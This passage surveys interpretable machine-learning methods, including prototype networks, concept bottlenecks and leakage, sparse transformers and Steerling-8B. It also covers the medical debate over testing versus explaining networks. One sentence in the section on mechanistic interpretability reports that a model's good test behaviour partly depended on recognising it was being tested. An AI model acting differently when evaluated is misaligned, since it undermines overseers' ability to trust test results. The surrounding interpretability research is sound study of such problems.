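ProtoPNet first uses a convolutional network to turn the photograph into a grid of cells, each containing a list of D numbers. In the example in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 × 7 cells. A *prototype* is also a list of D numbers. ProtoPNet calculates the squared distance between the prototype and every cell, converts small distances into high similarities, and uses the similarity of the closest cell.

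Take a photograph of a barn swallow, and let D be 2. One prototype, (0.9, 0.2), comes from the forked tail in a training photograph. In the new photograph, a cell of sky has the values (0.1, 0.1) and the cell at the bird's tail has the values (0.8, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.65 and 0.01, so the tail is the better match, and we can assume that it gets a similarity of 4. ProtoPNet repeats this for every prototype, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class:

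| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight for "barn swallow" | Weight for "house martin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forked tail of a barn swallow | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red throat of a barn swallow | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue back of a house martin | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| White rump of a house martin | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

"Barn swallow" scores 4 + 3 = 7 and "house martin" scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The explanation is that the bird's tail and throat look like those in two training photographs. Unlike a heatmap, this explanation includes the arithmetic that combined the evidence.

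According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, training repeats three steps:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes, while the final weights stay fixed.
2. Each prototype moves to the values of the nearest patch in a training image.
3. An optimiser adjusts the final weights, while everything else stays fixed.

Because of step 2, the user sees the same patch that the model compares with the new image. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes two extra losses. A clustering loss rewards the model when each image has a part close to a prototype, and a separation loss pushes images away from the prototypes of other classes.

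Nearly the whole model stays opaque, because it consists of the convolutional network that produces the grid, which can be a standard one such as a ResNet. The name "forked tail" is also only a viewer's interpretation, since ProtoPNet provides just two patches and a similarity score. The patches could match in shape, colour or the sky behind the bird. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) therefore adds a separate explanation of each prototype.

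The location of the match is also uncertain. ProtoPNet highlights the matching part by stretching its similarity map over the image, so each grid cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. But a cell's receptive field in a deep network is usually much larger, so the similarity may depend on pixels far outside the highlighted area.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose and name the concepts before training. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the general structure, which goes back to work by Koh and colleagues in 2020. A concept encoder g turns the input x into a score for each concept, and a label predictor f turns the scores into a prediction:

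ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Every training example needs concept labels c as well as the final label y. The loss has a part for each:

L = L_task(ŷ, y) + λ L_concept(ĉ, c)

Imagine a model that looks for severe arthritis in X-rays of knees, using the concepts "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint". Its label predictor is

ŷ = sigmoid(3 × spurs + 2 × narrowing − 2.5),

where the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. For one patient, the encoder gives bone spurs a probability of 0.2 and narrowing a probability of 0.9. The sum is 0.6 + 1.8 − 2.5 = −0.1, so the predicted probability of severe arthritis is 0.48.

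If this were a training example with both concepts and the disease present, the concept loss would be −ln 0.2 − ln 0.9 = 1.71 and the task loss would be −ln 0.48 = 0.74. Most of the concept loss comes from the bone spurs, so the next training step would mainly teach the encoder to recognise them.

A doctor who sees bone spurs in the X-ray can change the 0.2 to 1 without retraining the model. The sum rises to 3 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 2.3 and the probability of arthritis to 0.91. This correction, called a *concept intervention*, can also be used to test the model. If predictions don't improve when experts supply the right concepts, the label predictor isn't using the concepts as the experts would.

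Developers can train the encoder and the label predictor in three ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's concept scores. In joint training, both learn at once, so the task loss can also change what the concept scores represent.

The label predictor is often a simple weighted sum that anyone can check. The encoder is still a deep network, and its score of 0.2 for bone spurs comes without an explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga cites Margeloiu and colleagues, who found from saliency maps that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the image.

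### Concept leakage

A concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, as when a score for "sports" reveals gender. This is called *concept leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes *hard* concepts, which are either 0 or 1, from *soft* ones, which are probabilities. It defines leakage as the information about the label y that the soft concepts ĉ add to the hard ones c:

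leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about y, measured in bits. Suppose a concept is absent from every image, so its hard value is always 0, and the images are split evenly between two classes. The hard value leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If the soft score is 0.1 for images in one class and 0.3 for images in the other, it removes all the uncertainty, so the leakage is 1 bit.

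Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced almost exactly this situation. They trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept labels were always "no", so a predictor using them could only guess, with 50% accuracy. The predictor that received the soft scores was 69% accurate.

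Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept encoder without the odd and even labels, then fixed its weights before training the label predictor. Leakage still occurred because the predicted probability of a "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might score 0.03 and a 0 only 0.001, for example, and the label predictor can learn to use the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect as a projection into a space with fewer dimensions that preserves some of the data's structure.

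In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. The model had concepts for the signs of only two of them. If exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third number, so no predictor that uses only the two signs can have an AUROC above 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUROC of about 0.75. A person reading the scores would have thought that the model used only the first two signs, although it also used the third.

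Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether an extra, unlabelled unit would encode the missing information and keep it out of the named concepts. It didn't do so reliably, and sometimes it encoded information about the named concepts instead. Hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values, don't solve the problem completely either. Twenty of them have more than a million possible combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the data.

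### Measuring leakage and deciding how much to allow

Recent papers propose more systematic tests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. It then starts with the least relevant concepts, gradually adds the others, and compares how well the learned scores and the true values predict the label at each stage. If the learned scores for irrelevant concepts predict the label better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about the label.

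*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about their images, so a model that depended on the concepts' meaning could only guess the class. A label-free bottleneck still leaked strongly, because its final step could infer the class from continuous concept scores. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. These results are encouraging, but each test detects only particular kinds of leakage, so a model might pass both and still leak.

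Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. For example, a model that has to identify reptiles without the concept "scales" needs to get that information another way. If the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models so that they still predict well when people set all the concepts to their correct values, and calls leakage *benign* if it doesn't prevent this.

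This protects the doctor's ability to correct the arthritis model, but the doctor still can't tell what else the score for bone spurs contains. A defendant contesting a parole decision would need to know what else a score contains, because the hidden information might be race or gender. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may encourage such shortcuts, but regards them as a general problem of deep networks.

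Some designs instead give the label predictor a separate *side channel*, an unrestricted set of numbers computed from the input. A developer can then measure how much the side channel contributes to the prediction, but the named concepts may still encode information beyond what their names describe.

### Taking the concepts from a trained network

Another response to incomplete lists is to use concepts that a network has already learned. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes a method by De Santis and colleagues that works as follows:

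1. A sparse autoencoder extracts the most relevant features from an image network trained for the task.
2. A language model that can also process images describes each feature in words, and marks which training images contain it.
3. The researchers train a concept bottleneck on these labels and insert it into the original network.
4. For each prediction, the network may use only five concepts.

This partly answers the objection that designers can list only concepts they already know, although the language model still has to put each feature into words. The limit of five keeps explanations short and leaves less room for leakage, but doesn't eliminate it, because even one continuous score can carry hidden information. The researchers are considering additional bottlenecks to block the leakage.

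One approach produces a network that makes its predictions from extracted concepts. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) produces a similar explanation but leaves the original network unchanged. It learns groups of recurring image regions from a trained transformer and fits a scorecard to the transformer's decisions. An image counts as a school bus if it earns at least 5 points for areas such as windows, yellow panels and wheels. In one example, a bus earns 14 points and an ambulance earns 2, for its wheels.

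The scorecard is easy to follow, but it is a second model that imitates the transformer, so Rudin's objection applies. Tredowicz and colleagues say the scorecard doesn't reveal the transformer's causal mechanism. Its answers matched the transformer's on nearly all randomly chosen images, but when the "beagle" scorecard had to distinguish beagles from the five most similar classes, they matched only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

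### Constrained convolutional networks

Designers can also constrain one layer inside a convolutional network and leave the layers before and after it ordinary. One method adds a penalty during training when a filter responds in several separate places in an image or to several classes of object. If a filter responds strongly to both a bird's head and its feet, the penalty pushes it towards one of them. This makes the filter easier to label, but the penalty doesn't specify what the filter should detect, so a person still has to work that out.

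*Concept whitening* assigns a named concept to a particular axis of a layer. As Mahinpei and colleagues describe it, the layer first removes the correlations between its dimensions. It then rotates the activations so that examples of a concept have their largest values along the chosen axis. If pictures of striped things point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the rotation

u = 0.6a + 0.8b

v = −0.8a + 0.6b

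turns this direction into (1, 0). The first axis now stands for stripes. TCAV searches a finished network for such a direction, while concept whitening puts it in a known place during training.

A rotation doesn't discard any information, and the layer also has axes without a concept, so later layers can still use everything they could use before. Removing correlations doesn't make the axes independent either. If one value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero, even though the first determines the second. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network to recognise digits below 4, with axes for the concepts "1" and "2". It met the usual criteria for pure concepts, but they could still predict whether a digit was 1, 2 or 3 from any of the axes. One reason is that the criteria summarise each concept's activations in a single number, while later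 layers receive all the activations.

B-cos networks change the basic arithmetic in every layer, and they don't need named concepts. Ji and colleagues place them among networks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input itself:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) xᵢ + constant

A B-cos neuron has a weight vector of length 1. It multiplies the dot product of the weights and the input by a power of the cosine of the angle between them, so it responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and the first power of the cosine, the input (3, 4) is aligned with the weights and gives 5 × 1 = 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but its dot product is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so it gives 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

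For the input (5, 0), the neuron acts like a linear neuron with the weights 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), since 0.36 × 5 = 1.8. Multiplying these effective weights through all the layers gives a single weight for each pixel. Without biases, the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the output. A ReLU network without biases has this property too, but training B-cos layers also favours weights aligned with the input, so a picture of the effective weights tends to resemble the pattern that the network responded to.

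The result is a local explanation without a separate explainer. But the effective weights change with every image, and multiplying all the layers hides the intermediate steps. A user can see which pixels contributed to "barn swallow", but not what the intermediate layers detected or how the network would treat another bird.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network's intermediate steps readable. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

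After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, starting with all the weights and gradually keeping fewer. It also limits activations so that only about a quarter are nonzero at a time. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons, without anyone having to choose the concepts in advance.

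To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it with all other nodes mean-ablated. A *node* is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted its training data equally well.

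One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In `print("hello`, the next mark must be double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type of mark as its value. It therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

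Here is the second step with made-up numbers. The query at the last token is always positive, and if it is 5, the attention scores for the three tokens are 0, 5 and 0:

| Token | Detector (key) | Type of mark (value) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 0.987 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The head outputs 0.987 × 1, or about 0.99, and the positive sign makes a double mark more likely. If the text had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −1 and the output about −0.99, which would have made a single mark more likely.

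Removing the few nodes in a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would get the depth of long nested lists wrong, and it did. Such lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

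These explanations are unusually complete, but they cover very little of the model. The quotation circuit centres on two neurons and two attention channels, and it uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect them to the rest of the network. Some of its nodes also respond to things outside the task. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, estimated how much of such a model is readable when nobody picks the task. They took individual nonzero weights from the MLP blocks, set each to zero, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". They selected the best rule and tested it on new text. These are the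 shares of weights with a rule that worked reliably:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, and the comparison between the two story models is informative because they have the same architecture. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable short description. Some of these weights may have hardly any effect, and others may follow a rule that the language model didn't find. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

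Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate between their activations. This early work would make sparse models a post-hoc tool for interpreting existing networks, so researchers would again have to check that the sparse model matches the original.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied the idea of a concept bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. No suitable list of concepts existed for text as varied as its training data, so Madsen and colleagues built one automatically. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model gave each passage descriptive tags. They then grouped and filtered about 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model marked which of these concepts appear in each passage of the training data.

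Madsen and colleagues tested a sample of the concept names on people. Participants saw words characteristic of a concept and rated how well different names fitted, from 1 to 5. The automatic names scored 3.98 on average, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names are generally understandable, though it doesn't show that every name fits what Steerling-8B later learned.

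The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible words. It divides the transformer's output h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by its activation, and u is the same for concepts that the model discovers by itself. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), there are about 100,000 of these. The *residual* ε is whatever remains. Since the final step is linear, each part makes a separate contribution to a word's score. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the output weights for the word "goal" are (1.5, 0.5):

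| Part | Calculation | Vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "sports" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 2.7 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 × (0, 1.6) | (0, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Residual | what remains | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 3.5, the same score h would produce without a concept layer, because the residual always makes up the difference. The layer is therefore not a strict bottleneck, and only training can make the concepts account for most of the prediction.

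Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others:

- The concept loss compares the activations of the named concepts with the labels. A label says only that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the probability that at least one word expresses it. For three words with activations of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.84.
- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what the named ones leave out.
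- The independence loss penalises correlations between the named and the discovered concepts.

The developers also randomly switch off the residual during training so that the model learns to rely on it less. To limit leakage, they start by replacing the predicted concepts with the true labels, then do so less and less often. Late in the main training run, the named and discovered concepts began to overlap much more. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's growing reliance on its own predictions. They changed the independence loss in the next stage, and the overlap fell.

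*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version that had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because smaller test models were noticeably less capable without it. Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the training worked. The concept layer contributed over 84% of the word scores, but that figure combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a user can read in terms of the 33,000 names.

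Steerling-8B also has a built-in way to represent missing words. Most language models learn to predict the next word, but this one learns to fill in words hidden by a *mask* token. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information here", which makes it a more natural baseline for integrated gradients than a black image or a row of zeros. It solves only part of the baseline problem, because integrated gradients also uses points between the mask and the actual word, and such mixtures never appear in training.

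Putting a concept on the path to the output didn't guarantee that it could steer the model well. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model with its own concept directions. For about a third of the concepts, the concept layer didn't respond at any steering strength. Steering improved after they trained the model to respond to changes along these directions.

The transformer beneath the concept layer stays opaque. Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to find which words in the prompt activated a concept such as "sports". Researchers would still need post-hoc methods, such as probes and circuit tracing, to learn how the transformer got from those words to the concept.

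## The case for judging networks by tested performance instead

Nobody can interpret the transformer inside Steerling-8B, but supporters of the third view don't consider this a serious problem. They argue that people should trust a network if it performs reliably in careful tests, and that an explanation can't replace those tests. Much of this debate concerns medicine, where doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain.

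### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. But treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

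London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, evidence that something works should matter more than an explanation of why it works. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand means more missed diseases and more unnecessary tests, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He would have regulators treat networks much as they treat drugs. Developers would test a network on data from varied settings and compare it with standard care in prospective trials. Regulators would limit its use to the tasks on which it had passed these tests, and hospitals would keep auditing it.

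London doesn't apply this argument to every field. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, and he thinks it is reasonable to expect that of them. Engineers also build neural networks, but their knowledge of how these networks work is as incomplete as doctors' knowledge of many diseases.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods for explaining decisions about individual patients are unlikely to achieve what people expect of them in health care, such as earning the trust of staff and reducing bias. They recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to reach the same goals. Their objection is to the methods available in 2021, so better methods could in principle overcome it.

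### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of this approach is a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system estimated each woman's risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers followed the women for two years to count *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

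| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which was 338 out of 420 with AI. *Specificity* is the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared. Screening with AI support therefore found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

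The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support wouldn't raise the rate by 20% or more.

The counts also make the sensitivity result harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The two groups were randomly assigned and almost equal in size, so they should have had similar numbers of cancers. Some of the other 65 may be due to chance, and others may be cancers that would have appeared later or would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths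 from breast cancer.

Even so, this is much stronger evidence of benefit than any explanation of the network could have provided, and nobody had to understand the network's internal computation to get it. But radiologists still made the decisions and could judge each marked area for themselves. Sánchez suggests that AI support may help most when people can check its output this easily, although no trial has tested this. The Swedish trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography device.

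### An argument against reverse-engineering networks

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) question whether detailed interpretation can make AI safe. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A short explanation would also have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

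They add that the field has a poor record. In one of their examples, researchers thought they had identified what a neuron in BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. In another, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

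The argument from size, like Rao's theorem about short explanations, applies only to a complete account of a model, not to a single finding such as a hidden goal. The May 2025 judgement about the record is also dated, because researchers have since used Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to show that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on recognising them.

That finding fits what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, because it came from a single direction across many neurons and not from a circuit. They want researchers to study such large-scale patterns and use them to make models more honest or harder to misuse. They are therefore arguing against starting with neurons and circuits, but not for relying on tests alone.

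### Experiments on whether explanations help people

If explanations helped people notice a network's mistakes, they would be valuable even alongside thorough testing. Several experiments have found that they often don't.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula. The simplest formula used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This made the model greatly overvalue an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

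People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, even though most would have done better on typical apartments by following the model. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't.

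This last effect appeared in three of the four experiments. It disappeared in the one where participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and also when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. The formula had probably drawn their attention away from the apartment itself, a problem that better presentation can solve.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's formula that it gave too much weight to bathrooms, and they used this to design an apartment on which it would fail. Transparency helped them find a weakness in the model even though it hindered the model's users, so an experiment on users can't settle whether auditors need transparency.

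Explanations of image classifiers have had similar problems. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four methods with 950 people recruited online. The methods were Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, BagNet (which adds up evidence from small patches of an image) and ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree). All but Grad-CAM are inherently interpretable.

In one task, participants saw a network's prediction of a bird's species with an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

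| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice among four, when the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

When the network was wrong, participants picked the correct species out of four only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The inherently interpretable designs didn't solve the problem. For ProtoTree, people's ratings of how similar two image parts looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's scores.

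These results don't prove that the explanations caused people to believe wrong predictions, because no group judged the same predictions without explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* also objects that the experiment, unlike many of these models, hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class. The participants still valued explanations, and on average would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

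### Clinicians and a biased model

Experts might use explanations better than laypeople do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct. They then received predictions from standard models and from deliberately biased ones, and a random half of them also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

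| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps clearly showed the model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, infer that the model was estimating age, and conclude that its prediction was unreliable. A written warning that the model relied on the patient's age might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

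More recent evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, not a statistically significant improvement. The review rated just eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

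Explanations have helped in other studies, including the experiment on lung lesions that Hatherley and colleagues cite. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct, so an explanation that only made people more trusting would have raised their accuracy too.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* provides better evidence, because it includes cases where the AI was wrong. Some laypeople who had misunderstood a radiology report corrected their answer after seeing the explanation for an incorrect AI prediction. The paper suggests that explanations can prompt people to reconsider their own reasoning. Whether an explanation helps evidently depends on the task, the reader and the form it takes, so developers need to test explanations with the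 people who will use them.

### Testing people and networks together

A network's accuracy doesn't show how well people will perform when they use it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little from using it.

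Incorrect advice can also make people less accurate. In another study in the review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experiment exaggerates the risk in ordinary practice, because 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, but it shows that even experts may fail to catch an error.

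Supporters of the third view therefore need to test the network and the human decision-maker together, as the Swedish researchers did, because a hospital can't assume that the human will make up for the network's weaknesses. The case for explanations may also depend on whether a human makes the decision at all. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

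### Networks that pass by using shortcuts

A network can score well on a test for the wrong reason, which is called *shortcut learning*. One example is the network that read the word "portable" on X-rays. The word shows the type of machine used, which may indicate how ill a patient is but isn't a sign of disease in the lungs.

Suppose developers collect 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats sicker patients, so 700 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 100 at hospital B. Each hospital prints its own marker in the corner of the image. A network that uses only the marker, predicting pneumonia for everyone at hospital A and for no one at hospital B, will be right in 700 + 900 = 1,600 of the 2,000 cases, or 80%. If the developers test it on other X-rays from the same two hospitals, it will still score about 80%, although it can't distinguish sick patients from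 healthy ones within either hospital.

The developers could expose this shortcut by measuring accuracy within each hospital, covering the markers or testing on X-rays from a third hospital. But they have to think of the right comparison, and a network might instead rely on age, bone density or something nobody has considered. Looking inside the network, even with a simple heatmap, can suggest what to test.

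Sometimes the test data contain the same error as the training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers behind the experiment with biased models, gives the example of a dataset from doctors who underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A network trained on such data could learn that women have a lower risk, and it would then score well on test data with the same faulty diagnoses.

Sánchez describes a similar problem in a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health care spending as a measure of illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it selected too few Black patients. Researchers discovered this by comparing the algorithm's scores with direct measures of illness, without having to interpret its internal workings. In a simulation, using direct measures instead of cost raised the share of Black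 patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

London applies the same reasoning to a neural network that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk. Critics use the case to argue for interpretable models, because doctors might have relied on the network and sent them home. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs intensive care.

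This is a good reason to test a network for the exact decision it will support. However, the usual test, which compares predictions with past outcomes, would have confirmed the low risk for asthma patients. Researchers relying on testing alone would have needed a trial in which the network influenced admissions, and patients could have died during that trial. Someone who could interpret the model might have noticed the problem before any patient was at risk.

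### Data that change after deployment

Test results also become less reliable when the data change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports two evaluations of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Researchers also ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect patients' care. The data there differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a mammogram.

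Suppose a system flags every image that scores above 0.7, and a new scanner lowers all the scores by 0.1. A cancer that used to score 0.75 will now score 0.65, and the system will miss it. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 fixes this, and nobody has to know how the network calculates the score.

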